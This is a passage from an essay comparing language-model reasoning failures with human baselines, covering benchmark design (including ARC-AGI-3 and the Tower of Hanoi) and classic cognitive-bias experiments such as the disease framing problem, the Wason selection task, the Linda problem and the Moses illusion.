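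Two further results support the counting explanation. GPT-4 was right only 10.8 percent of the time when asked how far apart two letters were, although the distance was never more than two places. Guessing among the possible distances would have done better. GPT-4 also got one type of puzzle wrong in nine of ten cases even with code, and Webb and colleagues found that it had used the code to measure the distance between letters only in the case it got right.

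Lewis and Mitchell don't accept that the puzzles require counting. They argue that a solver only needs to know what "next letter" and "previous letter" mean in the new alphabet. They had already tested GPT-4 on this, and it named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one almost every time.

These findings can both be true because solving the puzzle takes two different skills. The solver has to notice that one letter is a step further along the alphabet than another to find the rule, then name the letter that follows a given one to apply it. GPT-4 was good at naming letters but, at least in the fully shuffled alphabet, bad at measuring steps.

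Researchers still disagree about whether measuring steps is an obstacle to making the analogy or part of making it. Lewis and Mitchell designed the puzzles to test an abstract grasp of order, and in their view the code did part of this task by turning unfamiliar strings of letters into familiar number sequences such as 5 6 7 8. Webb and colleagues respond that GPT-4 came up with this translation itself, and that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones.

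The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the answer. People failed about a quarter of the simplest puzzles, which would cap the ratio at about 4. But if GPT-4 understood analogies perfectly well and only had trouble counting, it would still have failed 78 percent of the time on Webb's puzzles. The cap would then be about 1.3, and a failure would be almost no evidence of whether it understood analogies.

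Counting also can't explain everything that Lewis and Mitchell found. They gave people and models grids of numbers with one number missing. GPT-4 got 81 percent right when the gap was always in the bottom right corner and 48 percent when it could be anywhere, while people went from 72 to 77 percent. The grids had no alphabet to count along, and GPT-4 could identify where the gap was. Perhaps a model trained to continue text has trouble filling a gap that isn't at the end, but that explanation would need evidence.

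### Checking the excuse

A defender who can always suggest another obstacle can excuse any failure as a "mere performance error". For example, the owner of a calculator that answers 7 to every question could insist that it adds perfectly but has a broken display.

Replacing the calculator's display would test the owner's excuse. If the right sums appear, the owner was correct, and if it still shows 7, the excuse fails. The same test works for people and language models. Whoever offers the excuse has to name the obstacle, and removing it should make the error disappear.

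Help given to a system during a test must not supply the ability being tested. If a calculator were given a new display that did its own arithmetic, correct answers would not show that the calculator itself could add. One safeguard is to give the same help to a system that clearly lacks the ability and see whether it also succeeds. If a few example sentences were enough to make any model produce good grammar, Lampinen's result would be much weaker evidence of grammatical ability.

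It also matters whether the error recurs. Lapses of attention should come and go, so a person who makes the same mistake on every attempt, when rested and unhurried, is probably not just inattentive. A lasting limit, such as a small working memory, can cause the same error every time, but the error should then disappear when the person has pencil and paper. If it persists after every plausible obstacle is removed, the best explanation is that the competence is missing. This is why Firestone's verdict on the networks that couldn't tell same from different is convincing.

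The car wash question falls between a competence failure and a performance failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed it consistently, which looked like missing competence. But Jo's instruction to state the task before acting fixed most of the failures without adding any facts, so the instruction probably removed an obstacle to performance. That explanation is plausible but not yet established, because nobody had identified the obstacle beforehand and the fix did not carry over to longer prompts.

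People's errors need the same treatment. Someone who calls the usual answer to the Linda problem a slip should identify its cause and show that people stop giving that answer when the cause is removed.

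## Which people set the baseline

Critics who call an error "unhumanlike" usually imagine a person who is attentive, well educated and never in a hurry. Buckner introduced the term "anthropofabulation" in 2013 because researchers were judging animals against such a person, and he later argued that the same bias distorts criticism of neural networks.

The bias has two parts. The first is defining an ability by how people use it. For example, if we say that only animals that navigate by sight can have a mental map, we rule out bats by definition. The second is overestimating how well people perform. Introspection and tradition suggest that we reason dispassionately, know our own motives and do not depend on our surroundings, but much psychological research contradicts all three beliefs.

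Some experiments in animal psychology compared chimpanzees with people under very unequal conditions. The people dealt with members of their own species, sat on a familiar caregiver's lap and handled objects they knew from home. The chimpanzees faced human strangers through Plexiglas and handled objects they had never seen. These differences seem too small to matter if you already believe that human thinking needs no such support. Psychologists now generally regard them as mistakes.

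Buckner defends image-labeling networks against the charge of brittleness, including those that label meaningless patterns "armadillo". He argues that such a pattern may really look like an armadillo, just as an inkblot can look like a duck to someone who knows it is only ink. Distinguishing what a thing looks like from what it is takes a further skill, which young children find hard and which nobody had tried to teach the networks. He also cites experiments in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks entirely on pictures altered to fool other networks. The newly trained networks did well on ordinary photographs, so the features that had fooled the others must carry real information, which people may be unable to see. On this view, the network's answer isn't obviously the mistaken one.

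A reviewer of Buckner's article objected that such networks may still be shortsighted in a way people are not, because they miss structural relations that seem obvious to us. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary from a 2024 panel on Buckner's later book, supports a similar point with test results. It describes a study that tested CLIP, a network that links pictures with text, on relations such as "cube behind cylinder". CLIP was right about 27 percent of the time on its training examples and never on new combinations. In another study, people correctly answered every question about pictures divided into panels, while the best model answered about 72 percent correctly.

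Those models are now old, but the panel result is a good answer to a charge of anthropofabulation. The human score isn't imaginary if people have been tested on the same task and succeeded. Buckner's point is a reason to measure people, and the results can count against the machine. His rebuttal also doesn't cover the failures discussed so far, because he explicitly excludes language and the transfer of learned strategies to very different tasks.

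### Online volunteers and workers

People who answer questions online are the easiest real people to measure. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, recruited 240 participants through Prolific. Each answered 30 questions from one of ten published tests of common sense and social understanding. The tests list a single correct answer to every question. On average, 63.5 percent of participants agreed with that answer, and fewer than half did on more than a quarter of the questions. For example, one test labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but most participants found it supportive.

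A researcher who treats 100 percent on such a test as the human level is therefore comparing models with a score that almost no one gets. The low agreement isn't good evidence that people are brittle, though, because many of the questions concern irony, dark humor or morality, and the answer key may be wrong.

Scores from online participants mostly show how people answer when little depends on it. More than a quarter of the people who saw the car wash question through a phone app got it wrong, and they had no reason to think carefully. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend including attention checks and a few easy questions with clear answers, and dropping participants who fail them. This works only if the easy questions are unlike the test questions, because otherwise the researcher removes the people whose errors the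 test would have counted.

Many published comparisons don't give enough information for a reader to judge such things. Cowley and colleagues found well-known claims of superhuman performance that did not state how many people took part or how the researchers had found them. In one study of image classification, the human side was a single person. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, ask developers who use a human baseline to report three things:

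- who the people were and how the developer recruited them
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the machine's
- how the developer got them to perform, which would include such things as pay, time limits and tools

A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer some other comparison. These demands are modest, but critics give none of this information for most of the language model failures they cite.

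### Adults with a diploma, and everybody else

Online participants are not a representative sample of humanity. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., March 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high school diploma. These people would get the same instructions, examples and tools as the machine. For each of ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, researchers would then report what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms.

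Percentiles improve on "human level" because they show that a system can be ahead of nearly everyone in one faculty and behind most people in another. Burnell and colleagues also avoid using the sample's top scorer as the standard, since the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The top score also depends partly on the size of the sample, because the best of a thousand people will usually beat the best of ten.

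They require a diploma because they want to know how systems will do in real-world situations, which call on knowledge that people usually get through formal education. That makes sense for their purpose, but it excludes a large share of the world's adults.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to include everyone. They grade a question by the proportion of the world's population, p, that would answer it correctly:

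level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred can answer a question at level 2. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start with the results of existing tests, describe the test-takers to a language model, and ask it to estimate how the whole world population would have done.

To check the method, the researchers had models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, a collection of public reasoning tests, the best model's predictions were off by 3 percentage points on average, while the subgroup's own scores would have been off by about 7. On TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren in mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was between about 0.5 and 0.7, compared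 with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted scores, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse on this more varied test.

Neither check tests the most important extrapolation, from people who have taken such tests to people who never have. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that errors grow with cultural distance. We can't learn much from schoolchildren about adults who never went to school, and some famous evidence suggests that such adults respond to test questions quite differently.

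### Luria's white bears

In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed peasants in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, many of whom had no schooling. He told them that in the Far North, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. Then he asked what color the bears were there. Many declined to answer. In *Cognitive Development*, not published until the 1970s, one man explains that he has seen a black bear and that people where he lives do not talk about things they haven't seen. The peasants did better on familiar subjects, such as where cotton will grow. People with even a little schooling usually answered the bear question easily.

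This fits the definition of brittleness, because people who had coped with the first problem failed the second when only the setting had changed, from cotton to bears.

Luria concluded that reasoning from stated premises alone is a skill people acquire through schooling and new kinds of work. Besides the refusals, he found that unschooled people who were asked to repeat a problem often turned it into several separate questions and lost the connection between them, which suggests that they had not understood it as a single argument.

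Sylvia Scribner, who studied similar problems in Liberia in the 1970s, thought the refusals had more to do with how people understood the question. She discussed a farmer who was told that all Kpelle men grow rice and that Mr. Smith does not, and was then asked whether Mr. Smith was Kpelle. The farmer replied that he could answer if he knew the man, but he didn't know him, so he couldn't. He was reasoning, but from his own premise about when a person is entitled to speak. Scribner found that when unschooled people did argue from the premises they were given, they usually reached the right conclusion.

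An experiment that Dias, Roazzi and Harris published in 2005 supports Scribner. Unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned from unfamiliar premises more successfully if the experimenter first said that the story took place on another planet. This made clear that personal experience was irrelevant, without helping with the logic. Luria's peasants had no such hint, and they were talking to a stranger from Moscow during forced collectivization, when it may have been wise not to vouch for things they hadn't seen.

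Scribner's reading explains the refusals better than an inability to draw inferences does, although it doesn't fully explain the garbled repetitions. A habit of answering only from experience may also be a real difference in how people think, even if it isn't an inability. A human baseline score partly measures familiarity with being tested, since an answer key would mark every "I can't say" as wrong. Language models have seen a huge number of exam questions, so in this respect they resemble people who went to school. If a model outscored Luria's peasants on syllogisms, much of its lead could come from that familiarity.

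### What "humans can solve it" means on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of colored cells, has a few possible actions, and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve 100 percent of the games at the launch in March 2026, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. The human figure does not necessarily mean that an ordinary person would win every game.

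The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and each had one attempt but could restart a level. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed all its levels, and otherwise sent it back to its developer. The 100 percent figure therefore results from how the foundation chose the games. It means that some people can solve each game, and it would be true even if no single person could solve them all.

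Two out of ten is also a low bar. If only one person in five could solve a game, there would still be a 62 percent chance that at least two of ten testers solved it. A game that only one person in ten could solve would pass 26 percent of the time.

For the 25 games that are open to the public, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people played and how many finished. The same data yield very different human scores:

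| Measure | Human result |
|---|---|
| Games solved by at least two people | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Attempts that solved the whole game | 145 of 342 (42%) |
| Attempts that solved the easiest game | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Attempts that solved the hardest game | 2 of 14 (14%) |

The foundation deliberately made the public games easier than the private ones it uses for official scores, so the typical success rate on the private games is probably below 42 percent.

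But some of the failures may reflect impatience. Half of all unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop. With $5 at stake per game, players had reason to abandon a hard one and try the next. The foundation excluded a few participants who raced through the games this way, but others may have done so less obviously.

The scoring narrows the group further. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model that needs the same number gets full marks for the level, and one that needs twice as many gets a quarter, because the formula squares the ratio. People who got stuck don't count toward the median, so on the last levels the baseline comes entirely from players good enough to reach them. In a forum post, momom2 complains that this guarantees a high human score and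 that the paper doesn't analyze whether the average person would reach it. That is a fair criticism of the headline figure, though the foundation deserves credit for publishing the data that expose the problem.

The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar weakness. Its human score of 100 percent meant that, for each task, at least two people had solved at least part of it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* says its author knows of nobody who has scored 100 percent on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems, and doubts that anyone could.

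None of this accounts for the results of March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5 percent. No reasonable way of counting would bring the human testers' score that low. But the gap closed within months. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2 percent. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on the adapted setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard one.

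The two setups differ mostly in what the model can remember. The standard setup carries over only the notes a model writes from one request to the next, while the adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize reasonably uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms. But the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players can remember what they were just thinking.

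### Is any human baseline too lenient?

Marcus holds that machines should do what people cannot, which would make every baseline above too lenient. He expressed this view when discussing *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the Apple study with the Tower of Hanoi results. In it, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and gradually made each one harder. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The study included no human participants.

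Alex Lawsen published the best-known criticism, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no answer could pass. He also argued that the largest Tower of Hanoi games required more text than the models could produce, and that their outputs sometimes included a note that the list of moves was being cut short. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, the models he tried could write one.

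The first criticism is correct, but it concerns a different puzzle. The program is weaker evidence because it appears in many textbooks, so a model could have memorized it. The length limit also can't explain the failures at eight discs, since a list of 255 moves fits easily within it.

An accumulation of random slips can't explain the failure either. Suppose the Claude model in the study solved the seven-disc game 75 percent of the time. If its errors were independent slips, equally likely on each of the 127 moves, it should have solved the eight-disc game about 56 percent of the time, but it almost never did. The model also reasoned less as the task grew, which suggests that it stopped working through the moves.

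In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that language models had completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model handled one move, and the system took a vote among several answers. The researchers supplied the strategy, so this isn't evidence that the models could have discovered it. But Shojaee and colleagues had also tried supplying the procedure, without success. The later system succeeded because no model had to keep a long sequence going by itself, and because voting removed occasional errors.

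People who understand the game would also struggle with a long sequence of moves. Someone who knows the procedure perfectly but makes an unnoticed slip on one move in a hundred would finish seven discs correctly 28 percent of the time and eight discs 8 percent of the time. If we required a perfect eight-disc game as proof of understanding, we would reject most such people. A human baseline that tolerates failure at eight discs is therefore not too lenient for judging understanding, though an engineer might disagree.

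### Matching the baseline to the question

To judge what a machine's failure implies about its understanding, we need to compare the machine with people who undisputedly understand the task, because the likelihood ratio depends on their failure rate. For the Tower of Hanoi, these would be people who can explain why the largest disc can't move until all the others are stacked on a single peg. A representative sample of adults would make failure look more compatible with understanding than it is, because many of them wouldn't know the procedure. The best player in a panel would bias the comparison the other way, because that person probably combines understanding with unusual care or luck.

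How many people qualify to set the baseline depends on the subject. Nearly every adult qualifies for the car wash question, but only specialists understand graduate-level chemistry. TasteVal, which tests judgment about which experiments are worth running, used recruited experts. Romero and colleagues report that even experts average only about 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

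For deployment, the question is instead whether using the machine would be an improvement, so the right baseline is whoever would otherwise do the job, working under the conditions they would face. Burnell and colleagues also insist that tests of cognitive faculties can't replace testing a system on the work it is meant to do.

This baseline can be low. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, looked at the data behind a 2023 study in which raters compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with those of physicians on Reddit. The raters judged 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22 percent of the physicians'. Collins found that the physicians' answers averaged 52 words, and that one advised a patient from a family opposed to vaccines to see a general practitioner, who would "sort you out bro". Collins observes that people who debate replacing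 doctors tend to picture an excellent doctor instead. The Reddit physicians are the right baseline for a patient who would otherwise have asked on Reddit, but not for one who would have seen a doctor in person.

Anyone who needed a list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi would use a few lines of ordinary code rather than ask a person, because the code would get every move right. Marcus is right to demand perfection for that purpose, and a language model that only matched a careful human would be a poor choice.

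## Framing effects and trick questions in people

Psychologists have spent decades altering problems and recording how people's answers change. Both sides of the debate about language models call the results human brittleness, but the results include at least three different failures, each of which resembles a different failure in machines:

- People change their answer when only the wording changes. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost its perfect score on the car wash question when the instruction that had helped it was moved into longer prompts.
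- People follow a familiar pattern that doesn't fit the problem. Models do this when they recite the well-known solution to a puzzle that someone has altered.
- People overlook a false assumption in a question. So do models that work through the numbers in a question about carrying water in a slotted spoon.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Two groups saw different descriptions:

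| Group | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| 155 students | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. Neither option is wrong, so we can detect the inconsistency only by comparing the groups. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have taken the sure option under one description and the gamble under the other.

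Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and that each additional life matters less to them than the one before. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favors the sure option. But 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favors the gamble.

The effect is real, though smaller than it first appeared. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples and found an effect a little over half the original size, statistically significant in 86 percent of the samples. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes a pooled analysis of more than 40 studies, in which 63 percent of people chose the sure option when it was described as lives saved and 41 percent when it was described as lives lost.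 A later survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect about as large as the one Klein and colleagues measured.

A less famous problem from the 1981 paper is more damaging to people, because it has a wrong answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance to lose $1,000

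Most students (73 percent) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so is better whether they win or lose. When another 86 students saw the bets already combined, all of them chose the better pair.

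### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the selection task in 1966. In a common version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and you can see E, K, 4 and 7. Someone tells you that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether that is true?

The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule doesn't restrict what is behind an even number. In 1970 Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled four experiments with 128 people. The most common choice, made by 46 percent, was the equivalent of E and 4. Another 33 percent chose only the E, and 4 percent correctly chose E and 7.

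Now suppose you are a police officer in a bar, checking that anyone who drinks beer is over 19. Each of four cards has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and you can see beer, cola, 22 and 16. Most people immediately see that they have to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Richard Griggs and James Cox gave a problem of this kind to 40 students in Florida in 1982. About three-quarters solved it, but none solved a version with letters and numbers.

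Both rules have the form "if P, then Q", and only P without Q can break such a rule:

| | Letters and numbers | Bar | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | E | beer | Yes |
| not P | K | cola | No |
| Q | 4 | 22 | No |
| not Q | 7 | 16 | Yes |

Griggs and Cox's students were therefore brittle, since only the setting had changed.

Everyday content doesn't always help. British students had done well on versions about travel and postage in the early 1970s, but Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* notes that Griggs and Cox could not reproduce those results with Americans. The American students had no experience of the postage rule, which required a more expensive stamp on sealed letters. But people can also do well without such experience. According to the teaching site InThinking, nearly 70 percent of people solved a version in which they played store managers checking that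 large receipts had an approving signature, though presumably few had ever done that job. In 1985 Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak found that people unfamiliar with the postage rule did about as well as those who knew it, once they heard a reason for it. People seem to bring general knowledge about permissions to these problems, such as what rules are for and who might be breaking them.

People have no such knowledge to use with letters and numbers, and many appear to pick the cards named in the rule. Jonathan Evans tested this in the early 1970s by putting "not" into the rule. If a card with an E must *not* have a 4, the right cards are E and 4. People still tended to choose those cards, so the habit that had led them to the wrong answer now gave them the right one. BERT's success on the argument test came from a similar habit.

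### Linda

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman published the Linda problem. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students at the University of British Columbia whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent wrongly chose the second.

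Here the misleading pattern is a stereotype. The description fits a feminist much better than a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the answer match the description more closely but also makes the answer less probable.

How often people make the error depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler asked people to imagine 100 women who fitted the description and to estimate how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The error rate was 22 percent, compared with 91 percent in the usual format. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about what such results meant, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They found that people could still make the error when estimating numbers.

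### Moses and the Ark

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson discovered this in 1981. They told participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but participants still gave the expected answer to 52.3 percent of such questions when they knew the correct name. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that the figure was only 26.5 percent when participants judged statements true or false instead. The error disappeared when "Nixon" replaced "Moses", so people do check the name, but only roughly.

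The false name can also sound like the true one. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first stepped on the moon. People usually accept the question, even though they know Armstrong was a jazz musician.

Perhaps people notice the mistake and politely answer the question the experimenter must have meant. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in four experiments with 914 people. They included "can't say" (later worded "This question can't be answered in this form") among the possible answers and explained when to choose it, so nobody had to correct the experimenter to be right.

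In an experiment on the Moses illusion with 200 online workers in the United States, people gave the "Moses" answer to 52.6 percent of the distorted questions. They later answered direct questions, such as who took the animals on the Ark. The error rate was still 52 percent when counting only the cases in which they knew the right name.

Financial incentives didn't help much either. Students in Cologne who could earn up to 12 euros for correct answers, and lost money for wrong ones, fell for about 8 of 20 distorted questions, while students without the incentive fell for between 9 and 10.

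*Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) used 20 questions with especially well-known answers. Distorted questions contained a false detail, such as asking what kind of meat is in the McDonald's sandwich known as the Whopper, which is sold by Burger King. A hundred Americans answered quickly and then again with as much time as they wanted. Their final answers were right 92 percent of the time on normal questions and 35.9 percent of the time on distorted ones.

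These failures belong in a human baseline because the participants demonstrably had the knowledge they failed to use. If people who know the right name fail 52 percent of the time, one such failure raises the odds that understanding is absent by a factor of at most 1.9.

### The case for the human answers

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others argue that many supposed errors are sensible answers to a question the experimenter didn't intend. Speakers normally have a reason for every detail, and listeners use those reasons to work out what the speaker means. Someone who hears about Linda's politics may assume they matter. They may also take "bank teller", next to "feminist bank teller", to mean one who isn't a feminist, and "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, quotes Gigerenzer as calling such inferences "extraordinarily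 intelligent processes".

Tversky and Kahneman had already tried to rule out some of these readings in their 1983 paper. When they described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When they asked which statement people would rather bet on, 56 percent made the error. A bet leaves little room to read "probable" as "plausible". Each change cut the error rate by about a third from the original 85 percent. If different people were relying on each reading, the two readings together could explain about two-thirds of the errors, but a substantial minority of people would still have got the problem wrong.

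Fiedler's result doesn't settle the matter. Asking "how many" removes the ambiguity of "probable", as Gigerenzer would stress, but it also makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other, which would help people with the reasoning itself.

Mandel defends people's answers to the disease problem by pointing out that "200 people will be saved" can mean that *at least* 200 will be. In an experiment with a similar problem about a war zone, 64 percent of people said they had read the number that way, and 30 percent said they had read it as exact. Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so on that reading the two descriptions are not equivalent. The framing effect appeared only among people who had read the numbers as minimums. It also disappeared when Mandel spelled out both halves of the sure option, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not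 be saved".

If Mandel is right, adding the word "exactly" should remove the effect. In his own test, the gap between the two descriptions shrank from 32 to 16 percentage points, but with about 38 people per group, the drop could easily have been chance. In *Exactly* (2013), a post on their blog Data Colada, the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in class for years. In his two most recent classes, which had 250 students in total, 63 percent chose to save exactly 200 people and 25 percent chose to let exactly 400 die.

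This is strong evidence that the "at least" reading isn't the main cause. Spelling out both halves removes the effect, as Kühberger also reports, but besides making the numbers exact, it reminds readers of the deaths in one version and the survivors in the other.

Kühberger describes another defence, by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, which the word "exactly" doesn't affect. People tend to describe a cup as half full when they expected it to be emptier. Someone who says that 200 people will be saved may likewise be hinting that this is better than expected, and a listener can reasonably infer that. In the experiment the wording carried no such information, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but the participants couldn't know that.

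Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended people's usual choices in the selection task in 1994, arguing that people treat the cards as they would treat evidence in everyday life. If you suspected that a certain dish was making guests ill, you would question the guests who ate it and those who fell ill. You wouldn't question everyone who felt fine, which is the equivalent of turning over the 7. This strategy is efficient when both the dish and the illness are rare, but it isn't the best one when there are only four cards.

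The drinking-law and letter versions of the Wason selection task share a logical form, but the drinking version includes information that the letter version lacks. The drinking law remains in force even if somebody breaks it, so people only have to find offenders, whereas the letter rule may itself be false. People also know in advance which combination the law forbids. This makes failing the letter version more excusable and passing the drinking version weaker evidence of logical skill.

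None of these defences helps much with the paired bets or the Moses illusion. The dollar amounts leave little room for interpretation, and the students recognized the better bet once they saw the totals. In the Moses experiments, the researchers told people that some questions were faulty and offered them the right answer.

### Would the same defence excuse a machine?

A language model might also choose the feminist bank teller. The defence of people who give this answer is that the question has a reasonable reading on which the answer is right, and that they gave the answer because of that reading.

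The claim about the reading is about English, so it applies to whoever answers. A grader who accepts the answer from a student should also accept it from a model. It doesn't matter that the model learned conversational conventions from text, since people also learn them from other speakers.

People's answers to the Linda and disease problems may come from a reasonable reading of the wording, but that explanation needs separate evidence when a model gives the same answers. Both problems appear in many textbooks and articles, often with the usual human answers. A model could repeat those answers without interpreting the wording at all, or repeat the textbook correction and look more logical than it is. Researchers can test the explanation by rewording the problem to rule out that reading, preferably in a new problem, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

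Jo came close to doing this by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the car was in the driveway. The model still gave the wrong answer most of the time, so a charitable reading of the question doesn't excuse those failures. Similarly, adding the word "exactly" didn't remove the framing effect in people.

Accepting the defence weakens the "people fail too" reply to the brittleness argument. If a person's answer to the Linda problem is reasonable, it isn't a failure and can't count toward the failure rate of people who understand. The same holds for the disease problem if its wording carries a hint. The reply would then have to rely on failures the defence doesn't cover, of which the Moses illusion is the best documented.

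## People and language models on the same altered problems

The experiments in the previous section tested only people, and most tests of machine brittleness involve only machines. Anyone comparing the two sets of results can choose a hard problem for one side and an easy one for the other. A few researchers have ruled this out by giving people and language models the same problems with the same changes.

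### Soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 questions about everyday scenes, most of them involving someone called Ali. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. Other scenes are about things that spill or break, or where things are after Ali turns around.

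Some questions differ by a single word, such as "stove" instead of "table". Others describe the same scene but leave out a different part, so the reader has to infer the cause instead of the outcome. Someone with a sound mental model of a kitchen should be able to answer all the versions.

The participants were 142 online workers, who answered 55 questions each in January 2025. The researchers had dropped another 20 for failing attention checks or answering too fast. The participants gave the intended answer 71 percent of the time, while guessing would have scored 50 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent. Small changes had large effects on people:

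| What changed | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Where the soup is when Ali turns on the stove | on the stove: 85% | on the table: 31% |
| What the reader has to work out | where the soup was: 95% | what happened to it: 31% |
| Whether an action changes an object's state (average of many scenes) | it does: 92% | it doesn't: 79% |
| What is on the table when Ali turns on the stove | coffee: 79% | stew: under 1% |

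The coffee and stew questions come from an additional set, which paired each of six scenes with 16 different objects. Only about 18 people answered each question in the main set, so the figures for single questions are rough. If a similar number answered each question in the additional set, "under 1 percent" means that nobody thought the stew would get colder.

Many models had trouble with the same kinds of question as people. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google that scored 61 percent, matched people most closely. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the questions into 22 groups by topic and format, and found a correlation of 0.89 between human accuracy in each group and how strongly Gemma favored the intended answer. The most accurate models resembled people less because they avoided many of the mistakes people made. But even DeepSeek-R1 tended to write more reasoning for questions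 that people often got wrong.

Lapses of attention might explain the low human scores, so Studdiford and Lupyan tested 70 more people and, later in the session, repeated the questions each person had got wrong. The odds of a wrong answer on the second try were 3.84 times as high for people who had first got the question wrong as for those who had got it right. For example, if 25 percent of those who were right the first time would fail on a second try, so would 56 percent of those who were wrong. Calculating this ratio requires repeating some questions that people first got right, but the paper describes repeating only the wrong ones. Its methods section also gives the group size as 49, not 70.

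The car wash survey lacked this kind of retest. It suggests that human errors are partly consistent from one attempt to the next. If so, ten failures by a model on the same question are stronger evidence than one failure, but much weaker evidence than they would be if people's errors were random. Some of the consistency may come from people remembering an answer they gave a few minutes earlier.

### Are the intended answers correct?

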